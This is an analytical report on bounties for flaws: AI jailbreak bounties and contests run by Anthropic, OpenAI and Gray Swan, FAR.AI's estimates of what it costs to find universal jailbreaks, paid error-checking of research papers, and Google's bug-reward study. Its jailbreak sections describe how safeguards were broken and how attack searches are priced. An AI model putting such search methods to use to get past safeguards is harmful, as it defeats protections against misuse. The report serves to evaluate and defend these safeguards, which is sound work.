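In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and invited people to attack classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that round closed, the company moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four safeguards, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It defines a flaw as high-risk if it produces sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it does so for all eight.

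| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Anthropic changed the rules here too. For the last two safeguards, it replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and shifted prize money towards universal jailbreaks.

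The production version withstood 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, but a safeguard no better than the first could easily have had the same result. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks of the first safeguard in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and if the finds came at random, there would be none about 32% of the time.

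By the same calculation, the two-stage version was probably harder to break, at least for the people in the bounty. At the first safeguard's rate, 569,000 queries would produce 3.3 universal jailbreaks on average, with only a 4% chance of none. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the flaw existed even though the prize went unclaimed.

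Anthropic has also used bounty results as evidence in a formal safety argument. Its policy for scaling up models required it to show that certain models would resist persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites both early trials in support. The report also warns that the deployed classifiers were smaller and were designed to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to break. Anthropic therefore replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The prototype that had survived the first trial blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence that the release candidate resists old attacks, but people looking for new attacks would adapt to the new system.

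### OpenAI and Gray Swan

OpenAI has run a similar series on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Participants applied or were invited, and signed a confidentiality agreement. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) extended the scheme to GPT-5 that September, with the same prizes and testing from 16 September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

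The next version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026 with five questions instead of ten. In July OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any of these rounds, how long they spent, or whether anyone won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won, because a company might raise it after a year without winners or after learning that jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the prizes went unclaimed. The announcements show that OpenAI was willing to pay for a flaw, but they provide little evidence about whether the safeguards work.

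Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which participants try to break models from many companies. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants broke every vendor's models when it opened its Arena in September 2024. They broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever participants could usually break them within about a day. Even when every model breaks, a contest still ranks the safeguards by how long each one lasted.

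The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 members on Discord. Fredrikson says that models have since become much more robust, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The newer tests involve AI agents that browse the web and take actions, and setting up an attack on one takes more technical skill.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest on hijacking agents through the material they read, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reported on the launch before there were results. If the pool of capable people is shrinking, an unclaimed prize in 2026 may be weaker evidence of a safeguard's strength than one in 2024 was, even with the same number of participants.

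### The probability of silence

Suppose a universal jailbreak exists, and let p be the chance that any one participant finds it and reports it. If n participants work independently, the chance that nobody reports anything is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the 183 people in Anthropic's first trial, the chance that nobody claims the prize falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%. A higher p would make that chance even smaller, so 1.6% is the 95% upper bound on p. For large n, 3/n gives nearly the same answer.

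This bound limits how easily the participants could have found a flaw, but it does not directly show whether one existed. If p were 1.6%, about 16 in a thousand similar attackers would still find it. If p were 1 in 339, the rate of universal jailbreaks among the people Anthropic counted in the demo, there would be a 58% chance that none of the 183 people found one. The two trials' results are therefore compatible with safeguards of equal strength, despite their different headlines.

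An unclaimed prize should therefore change a sceptic's mind only a little. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that a flaw of this difficulty existed should still be about 84% sure afterwards. It would be strong evidence against a flaw that each participant had a 5% chance of finding, because 183 people would almost never all miss it.

The 1.6% figure also depends on assumptions that real contests break. The first is that participants work independently of each other. If they read the same forums and try the same published tricks, each additional person adds little evidence. If the 183 people fell into 30 groups, and everyone in a group tried the same things, n would effectively be 30 and the bound would rise to 9.5%. Sharma and colleagues found that their participants used a wide range of methods, which counts against overlap on that scale, but they didn't measure the overlap.

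Many participants may also have barely tried. If only 50 of the 183 made a serious attempt, the bound is 5.8%. Anthropic's threshold of 15 queries is low, and the central estimate of 4,720 hours averages about 26 hours each. In the demo, the four people who passed every question needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, so the typical participant in the first trial may have stopped too soon.

Hours are a better measure of effort than the number of people. With no successes in 4,720 hours, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. This is limited reassurance, because ten people working full time would put in 1,600 hours in four weeks.

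Finally, someone may find the flaw and not report it. The p in the formula is the chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the chance that a finder reports it. The chance of finding it could be as high as 3.2% if half of finders report it, or 8.1% if one in five does. If no finder would report it, the contest puts no upper limit on that chance. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that its bounty would be less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and it pays contractors to watch for black markets in them.

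Participants also differ in skill, so the bound applies to their average chance of success, which can be low even when one person's chance is high. Suppose one expert has an even chance of success and the other 182 people have none. The average across all 183 is below 0.3%, and the group will fail half the time. This may be what happened with Anthropic's two-stage safeguard, which withstood the bounty and then fell to experts with automated tools. A malicious expert could also have a much better chance than the average participant.

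### Schneier's objection

Cryptographers debated what an unclaimed prize shows long before AI jailbreak bounties existed. Companies used to offer large sums to anyone who could break their encryption, then advertise that nobody had. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) gives three reasons to ignore such contests.

The contests were unfair because the sponsor decided what attackers could see and what counted as a win. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted message and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other methods. Nobody controlled the analysis, either. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may repeat the same work rather than do 1,000 hours of distinct analysis, and they may not be competent.

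Schneier's third reason was that the prize money was a weak incentive. At $125 an hour, $10,000 paid for two weeks of work by a competent cryptanalyst, who might find nothing, lose to someone faster, or never see the money. He compared the contests to offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody did, perhaps no capable burglar had heard of the offer, or one had looked around and decided to come back when there was something better to take. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), turned this last possibility into a fourth objection, that someone who broke a product might wait for it to ship and then profit from the flaw.

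Much of this applies to jailbreak bounties. Anthropic's first trial paid about $20 per hour of estimated effort, far below what Schneier thought a competent analyst cost in 1998. The company's safeguards report gives a much higher rate of $520 an hour, dividing a $26,000 reward by the 50 hours a skilled person might need, but this assumes that the person is certain to succeed. The demo produced one universal jailbreak for 3,700 hours of work, and at that rate $26,000 comes to $7 an hour. Low pay makes the absence of a winner less surprising, but it doesn't prove that nobody tried, since some people take part for the challenge or the reputation, as Schneier said cryptanalysts did.

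A bounty programme can also pay few rewards because few people take part or the judging is strict, even if the system is insecure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the handful of rewards paid under OpenAI's general safety bounty. Its author thinks robust systems are the most likely explanation, but can't rule out that few people knew of the programme or that OpenAI judged reports narrowly.

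The best reply to Schneier uses his own standard, that a system becomes trustworthy through the amount of analysis it has received. He allowed that some contests were fair, and he ran one himself, offering $10,000 for the best criticism of his cipher Twofish, whatever form it took. A contest documents analysis if the organizers record who took part, how long they worked and what they could see. Anthropic recorded all of this in its first trial, and paid for partial breaks as well as complete ones. Readers learned considerably more from the trial than they would have from a prize announcement alone, and more than they would have from no test.

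Restricted access is also less of a problem for chatbots than for ciphers. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything except the key, so a contest that hides the algorithm doesn't test the cipher against that attacker. Most people who want to misuse a company's chatbot can only send it messages, as the participants did. The trial provides much less evidence about an attacker who had stolen the model.

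The reply does not answer Schneier's point about competence. Logs can record that people spent 4,720 hours on a system, but not whether they were the right people. On balance, a well-recorded contest supports the limited claim that people like these, with this access, did not find a universal jailbreak in this many hours. "Our safeguard resists universal jailbreaks" is a much broader claim. For the two-stage system, the limited claim was true and the broader one was false.

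### Reporting what it costs to break a safeguard

Another approach is to assume that every safeguard can fail and estimate the price of breaking it. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, did this for four models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks.

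Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. Neither kind of search found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in all. The expected cost is roughly

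price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works × a correction for near-copies.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of attacks survive the first check, and one attack in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack on average, so finding a universal attack costs $0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. The correction raises this estimate if the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because a search is then more likely to miss them all. With real data, the estimates for Grok ran from $102 to $206 in the four fields where the search succeeded, and those for Gemini from $307 to $581.

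The correction for near-copies addresses Schneier's complaint that ten people may all have tried the same thing. Timm and colleagues measure how many building blocks each pair of attacks shares, and count a group of overlapping attacks as a smaller number of independent ones. A sponsor that logged participants' methods could do the same for a bounty. If the average overlap between pairs of Anthropic's 183 participants had been 10%, they would have counted as 183/(1 + 182 × 0.1), or between nine and ten, independent people. The upper bound on p would then be about 27% instead of 1.6%.

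For the models that withstood the attacks, the leaderboard shows a cost of "more than $14,200". This figure rests on the same reasoning as the probability of silence, applied to attacks instead of people. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. Grok and Gemini have the same figure in biology, where random search found nothing, even though the formula starts from each model's own price per query. The figure is therefore better read as a common minimum than as an estimate for any particular model.

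The figures also leave out a good deal:

- They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they don't price anyone's time.
- They come from random search. For Grok, 385 of the 500 expert-made attacks were universal, about 12 times the rate of the random ones.
- They exclude methods that adapt to a model's responses, which could be cheaper or could break the models that held.
- The automatic grader missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

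The ranking of the models is more robust than the dollar amounts. It stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first check, the pass mark and the other settings.

Outsiders could also check the leaderboard's own claims. In the launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every field tested. But in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one field, and neither random search nor the experts found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI was more careful in the launch statement about the models that withstood the attacks, writing that their result "is not a certificate of safety".

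A cost estimate depends less than a bounty on who takes part. It is also useful whether or not the safeguard breaks, because a buyer can use it to compare two models that both failed. But FAR.AI tested combinations of methods it already had, whereas a bounty can attract people with ideas the sponsor has never considered. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage safeguard were not limited to a fixed list of methods.

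Sponsors could also report how many hours it took to break a safeguard, provided they included the hours of participants who failed. The four people who passed every question in Anthropic's demo spent an average of 50 hours each, but all 339 participants together spent 3,700 hours, or 925 for each complete pass. Someone who already has the right skills would need closer to 50 hours, while someone who has to recruit a crowd and hope it includes such a person would need closer to 925 hours of work in total.

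## Paying people to find errors in research papers

Psychologists began paying outsiders to check research papers before AI companies paid anyone for jailbreaks. The checks covered the papers' data and code too, so critics could challenge the evidence as well as the conclusions.

Ruben Arslan, a German psychologist, first tried it on his own work. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that an anonymous form for reporting mistakes drew only one submission, which led to a published erratum. He then set aside half of a fellowship grant to pay people who found errors in his papers.

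### Five critics and one manuscript

In May 2020 Nicholas Coles and three co-authors gave a manuscript to five paid critics shortly before submitting it. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) organised the trial with Coles and Arslan and describe it in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. Twenty-two people answered a call for critics on social media and a blog. The organisers picked five at random, one each for the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, and the reproducibility of the code, and a "wildcard" with any other skill.

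Each critic got $200, three weeks, and full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also promised a charitable donation for each distinct critical error. The critics sent in 107 reports. Arslan, the neutral arbiter, read the authors' replies and accepted 18 issues. He valued a major error at $100, a minor problem with reproducing the results at $20, and anything easily fixed at $10.

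Of the $660 donation, $500 was for five major errors, and the remaining $160 is consistent with three reproducibility problems and ten easy fixes. Two of the major errors were unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The others were a poorly designed and described sample size calculation, a misreported statistical test, and missing information about the participants. Including the critics' fees, the trial cost $1,660, or $92 per accepted issue and $332 per major error. These figures exclude the time Arslan spent on 107 reports, about one in six of which produced an accepted issue.

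Coles and his co-authors held the manuscript back and started a new study to address some of the problems. The organisers had chosen not to offer the critics co-authorship, because a critic who will be named on a paper has a reason not to discredit it. The critics said afterwards that the donations had not motivated them much. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020), the wildcard critic, Tiago Lubiana, wrote that he knew nothing about psychology but could read code and might spot a few statistical mistakes.

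Lakens and Tiokhin concluded only that such a review "can be done". A pilot with one manuscript from willing authors can't support a stronger conclusion. ASAPbio's *Red Team Market* describes a service that grew out of the pilot and sells independent criticism of social science.

### ERROR

The largest programme of this kind, ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), started in February 2024. It pays specialists to check highly cited papers in psychology and related fields. Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern lead it with Arslan. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, the programme has 250,000 Swiss francs to last until January 2028, and its organisers arbitrate how severe each error is.

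*Cash for catching scientific errors*, published in Nature in August 2024, reports that a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Authors earn 250 francs for answering questions and sharing data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported a minimum payment of $285 for reviewers who find no errors.

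Reviewing a clean paper can therefore cost 1,500 francs, and reviewing one with the worst kind of error can cost 3,750. The organisers planned to review 100 papers, so their budget allows an average of 2,500 francs per paper before administrative costs.

ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024 the organisers had selected 134 papers and got consent for 17. Some authors no longer had the data, some said they could not legally share it, and most did not answer.

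Russell Poldrack of Stanford University carried out the first review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of the studies it covered. He found miscopied values, some overlooked studies and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which affected the results. ERROR's verdict of "minor errors" was based on this partial check. Wessel's trainees then rechecked every study in the survey and found more mistakes, but also introduced new ones. Wessel also ran a simulation, which gave a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one error the review had missed.

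In January 2025 ERROR announced that it had found its first major error, in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues that linked police killings to regional racial bias (ERROR, 2025). The reviewer, Will Lowe, found that the error affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended a correction. Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the project had published four full reviews by July 2025. At that pace it would complete about 11 reviews by January 2028.

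A major error in one of four papers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, even if the four had been chosen at random. The sample wasn't random, because authors who expect trouble can decline. Wessel also knew Elson from college and discussed with him which paper to submit. ERROR's early results show what a paid reviewer can find, but they are weak evidence of how often influential psychology papers are wrong.

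A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that an author could commit fraud by planting mistakes and splitting the bonus with a friend who reports them. Elson and a co-leader replied that ERROR doesn't let authors nominate themselves or their reviewers, and that the author would have to wait for the flawed paper to become influential. This answer is convincing for psychology, where the bonus is small and the wait is long, but it would be weaker for a company's safety claim, which can matter on the day it is published.

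### Contests for criticism of arguments

GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, offered prizes in 2022 for criticism of its cost-effectiveness estimates. Its Change Our Mind contest drew 49 entries. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000. One winner, Noah Haber, criticised the method rather than any particular number. He argued that, because the estimates are uncertain, GiveWell will tend to choose programmes whose estimates are too high if it funds those with the highest estimates.

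GiveWell gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier, unsolicited critique had inspired the contest. The institute had pointed out that GiveWell's model of deworming treatment assumed that income gains would not fade over time. GiveWell estimated that allowing for fading would lower its figure for deworming by 10% to 30%. So the clearest change to a conclusion came from critics who had not been promised payment.

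Another contest that year paid outsiders to propose methods rather than find flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, asked for ways to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. The centre's researchers then looked for a case in which each method would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Although nobody solved the problem, the contest was useful because most of the money went to ideas that the researchers could find a failure in but had not already considered.

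A member of an online AI alignment forum offered $1,000 in their user profile to anyone who changed the member's view, and reported that nobody had tried. The member thought this was because people gain status by proposing solutions but mostly annoy others by refuting them. Another user said they rarely looked at profiles and hadn't known about the money. GiveWell, by contrast, advertised its contest, set a deadline, and said which estimates it wanted people to criticize.

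### Rege's proposal for machine learning

Amit Rege's essay *The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes a bounty that doesn't require authors' consent. Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, models and test data, so outsiders can check a claim without asking. Rege reports finding something wrong in about a third of the papers he reads closely enough to build on. Usually nobody corrects the record. Conferences make this worse because they have no official process for correcting accepted papers, as *Position* (2025) notes in arguing for a conference track devoted to refutations.

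Rege would start with 100 papers from 2022 to 2024, favouring heavily cited papers and those used in products. A rotating panel of three senior researchers would judge each alleged flaw. Authors would get a fixed period to reply, and their replies would be as prominent as the criticism. The programme would publish everything, including unresolved disputes.

He puts the total at $3–5 million, covering rewards, judging, infrastructure and computing. That is $30,000 to $50,000 per paper, or 10 to 17 times ERROR's average budget. The table shows how many findings the money would buy if all or half of it went to a single kind of flaw.

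| Flaw | Approximate reward | Findings for the whole budget | Findings for half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions turn up in the training data | $5,000 | 600–1,000 | 300–500 |
| Authors chose settings without reporting it, and the choice reverses the main result | $10,000 | 300–500 | 150–250 |
| The central claim fails a faithful replication | $15,000 | 200–333 | 100–166 |
| Leakage of test information invalidates the conclusion | $25,000 | 120–200 | 60–100 |
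| The baselines, the methods used for comparison, are fabricated or impossibly strong | $50,000 | 60–100 | 30–50 |

A pilot would probably not need that many rewards. Suppose a third of the papers have one payable flaw each, and the 33 flaws are 15 cases of contaminated training data, eight of unreported settings, six failed replications, three leaks and one fabricated baseline. The rewards would come to $370,000, or 7% to 12% of the budget. Most of the money would then be available for computing and judging, which fits Rege's view that paying the bounty is the easy part and most of the design work is in the adjudication.

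He also thinks the pilot would be informative even if it went badly. For instance, if critics and authors could not agree on what counts as a flaw, the field would learn that it has no shared standard for what an experimental claim means.

### How many errors AI papers contain

Rege's "about a third" is one reader's impression. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tried to count errors systematically by having GPT-5 read 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences (NeurIPS and ICLR) and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, and a second copy tried to filter out false alarms.

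The program flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The program classified most mistakes as minor, but it flagged at least one that might affect the results or their interpretation in 24% of papers from ICLR, 31% from NeurIPS and 36% from TMLR, or about 27% for the three venues combined.

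One of the serious errors was in a 2021 ICLR paper, which contained a theorem that a certain network always gives different graphs different representations. The program flagged a step in the proof, and the human checker then built a counterexample. One graph has two unconnected points with the values 0 and 2, and the other has two unconnected points with the values 1 and 3. The network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The final representation pools the values from before and after the layer, so both graphs end up as {0, 1, 2, 3}, which shows that the theorem is false.

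Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 possible mistakes the program had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They did the checking themselves, and they drew the 60 papers only from those with a potentially serious flag, so the figure may not hold for the whole collection. They agreed with the program less often about severity. Of the 100 confirmed mistakes that the program or a human rated serious, both rated 62 serious.

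They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the program caught 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, the true number of errors per paper would be about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.4. This estimate is rough at best, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The 27% and Rege's third cover different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Bianchi and colleagues told the program not to comment on experimental design and gave it only the text. It could not discover that test questions had leaked into the training data, or that the authors had tuned their own method more than the methods they compared it with. Nobody has yet measured how common those flaws are in a comparable sample, and Rege's bounty would mostly pay for finding them.

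### Can a machine do the checking?

Rege argues that many errors in machine learning can be checked mechanically, meaning that anyone who runs the right procedure gets the same answer. A critic can search the training data for the test questions, rerun a baseline with as much computing power as the new method had, or repeat an experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. He estimates that repeating an experiment this way takes about five GPU-days. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that costs a few hundred dollars.

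Programs that check only the text have become very good at finding known errors, at least in some tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark from papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models caught about 30% of the errors, and Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July 2026. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

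*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a lower figure for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The models had found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made harder ones. A high catch rate therefore depends partly on who planted the errors.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. This matters for Rege's second tier, because an unreported search through many settings is also an omission. A critic can rerun the experiment and show that other settings reverse the result, but would need the authors' records to show that they had tried those settings and not reported them.

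Rerunning experiments is also hard to automate. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine-learning results. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model. Its success rate was 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against the paper. Suppose 20 of 100 papers with everything released are irreproducible, and the agent reproduces 41 of the other 80. It fails on 59 papers, but only 20 of those failures reveal a flaw, so a bounty hunter who submitted every failure would be right about a third of the time. Better agents will improve these odds, but someone will still have to work out whether the error is in the paper or the replication.

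Rege's view is strongest for narrow questions about public material, such as whether a particular test question appears word for word in a published training set. It is weaker when the critic has to choose the procedure. The name-completion circuit's score, for example, changed with the test settings, and deciding which settings are reasonable takes judgement.

Finding errors cheaply also creates more work for whoever reads the reports. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about four cents for each planted error it caught, but only 71 of its 512 comments on ten papers identified planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the other 441 were right. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid readers $2.56 for each error they find in his books. According to Newsroom America, he stopped accepting reports for a time in November 2026 because readers using language models could produce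 them faster than he could check them.

A sponsor can run a text checker on its own paper for less than 50 cents, the price Bianchi and colleagues give for theirs. Outsiders' time is better spent on errors that can't be found from the text alone, and to find those they usually need the code, the data or the model.

### Will authors retaliate?

Rege worries most that critics will find real errors and the authors will then punish them in ways the programme can't prevent. The people best placed to find errors are often doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whose careers depend on the goodwill of established scientists. Hussey told Nature that this is why ERROR tries to match reviewers with authors who have similar standing.

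Authors have responded well to these programmes so far. Hehman and his co-authors responded to the major error by publicly thanking ERROR and the reviewer. Coles acknowledged his critics' points and ran another study. But these authors had all agreed to the review. ERROR had no consent for 117 of the 134 papers it selected, and any hostile authors would most likely be in that group. Rege's programme would review such authors' papers without asking them.

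The best-known case without a bounty is mildly encouraging for students who fear retaliation. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate an influential paper on government debt by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. He found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff had supplied the data and admitted the errors, though they stood by their overall conclusion. Students who find an error and keep quiet leave no record, so the known cases probably make retaliation look rarer than students fear.

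Authors are at risk too. Wessel chose a paper he had written alone so that a review could not hurt a former student who was still looking for a permanent job. Most machine-learning papers have several authors, often including students, and Rege's plan would give none of them a veto. He acknowledges that individual researchers could face coordinated attacks and says the design must protect authors as well as critics.

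Authors who dislike the scrutiny can also stop releasing their code, which is less conspicuous than retaliating. Rege warns that a bounty would encourage this if it favored the papers that are easiest to check. The *RECLAIM* results suggest that withholding code would help authors avoid scrutiny, since the best agent did far worse on papers without code.

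## How reward size changes who takes part and what they find

ERROR pays bonuses of up to 2,500 francs, and Rege would pay up to $50,000 for a single flaw. Nobody has compared the effect of either sum with that of a larger or smaller one. Software companies have run bounties for longer, and in July 2024 Google raised its rewards enough for researchers to look for an effect.

### Google's 2024 increase

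Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. It then raised the maximum for top-tier bugs from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed about the same. Top-tier bugs affect the company's most sensitive web domains or have global impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The researchers all worked at Google and used company data that outsiders can't check.

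Wang and colleagues counted confirmed vulnerabilities after removing duplicates, and report 957 bugs from 487 people. (Their monthly averages add up to about 927.) They compared these with two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. These produced 367 bugs from 199 people. Few bug hunters moved between the programmes, and as far as they knew, no major competitor changed its rewards during the study.

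The main programme received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the reward increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%. The average for the comparison programmes rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. The higher rewards may not have caused the main programme's rise, since its numbers might have been climbing already. To check this, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at July. The second line was about 10 bugs a month higher, but the 95% interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the data are compatible with no jump at all.

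Google had also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, with its own publicity. When the researchers removed the cloud bugs, leaving 500 others, the total no longer rose.

The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs. Top-tier bugs rose by three a month, and the gap between the trend lines was 2.3, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028). High-merit bugs, whose reports Google's reviewers had marked as exceptional, rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, but the gap for these fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). Both increases remained when the cloud bugs were excluded, and the comparison programmes had no significant increase in either kind of bug.

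Some of the increase could still come from a change in how bugs were labelled. The paper's reward tables have different columns before and after July 2024. The old top column covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and the new one covers "Tier 0" domains and global impact. If reviewers sorted later bugs by different rules, some would have moved into the top tier only because the rules changed. The high-merit result doesn't depend on the tiers, but is reliable only if reviewers kept the same standard for an exceptional report.

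### Elasticity and the price of one more bug

Elasticity measures how strongly findings respond to pay, and is the percentage change in valid findings divided by the percentage change in reward. High-merit bugs rose by 211% while the average payment for one rose by 157%, giving an elasticity of 1.34 (211/157). An elasticity above 1 means findings grew proportionally more than pay. For bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.24.

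Wang and colleagues estimate 7.24 for the top tier, with a 95% interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because top-tier bugs were rare. The paper's other figures imply about six of them in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Two more in the earlier period would have cut the estimate to about 5. The high-merit estimate is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so the true figure may be below 1.

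These calculations use the average reward Google paid, which changes with the mix of bugs as well as with the published rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the published rewards hadn't changed. Some of the apparent price increase in the main programme may also reflect a better mix of bugs.

Each additional bug also cost Google more than the average payment. For high-merit bugs, the company paid about 1.50 × $5,064 = $7,600 a month before the increase and 4.67 × $13,017 = $60,700 after it. It therefore spent $53,100 more a month for 3.17 more bugs, or about $16,800 per additional bug. This is higher than the new average reward of $13,017 because Google also paid the higher rate for the 1.50 bugs a month it would have received anyway.

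If R₀ and R₁ are the average rewards before and after, and η is the elasticity, the same calculation simplifies to

cost of an extra bug = R₁ + R₀/η.

The second term is the extra paid for findings that would have come in anyway, and it grows as elasticity falls. The table applies the formula to the three groups for which Wang and colleagues give full figures. The groups overlap, so their costs can't be added together.

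| Kind of bug | Bugs per month | Average reward | Elasticity | Cost of each extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 | $16,800 |

An extra high-severity bug cost more than twice the new average reward, whereas an extra high-merit bug cost only 29% more than the average. A sponsor that raises every reward will therefore spend much of the money on findings it would have received anyway. Raising rewards only for the kinds of findings that become more numerous with higher pay should cost less.

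All these costs are calculated as if the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If they caused half of the extra high-merit bugs, each of those bugs cost about $28,500. The figures also leave out the time engineers spent reading reports, most of which did not lead to a bug. Wang and colleagues could not tell how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found without the bounty.

### A few productive newcomers

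After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, about as many people sent it their first report each month as before. The vast majority of newcomers never find a valid bug, but those who joined after the increase included a small group who found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from Google's other programmes.

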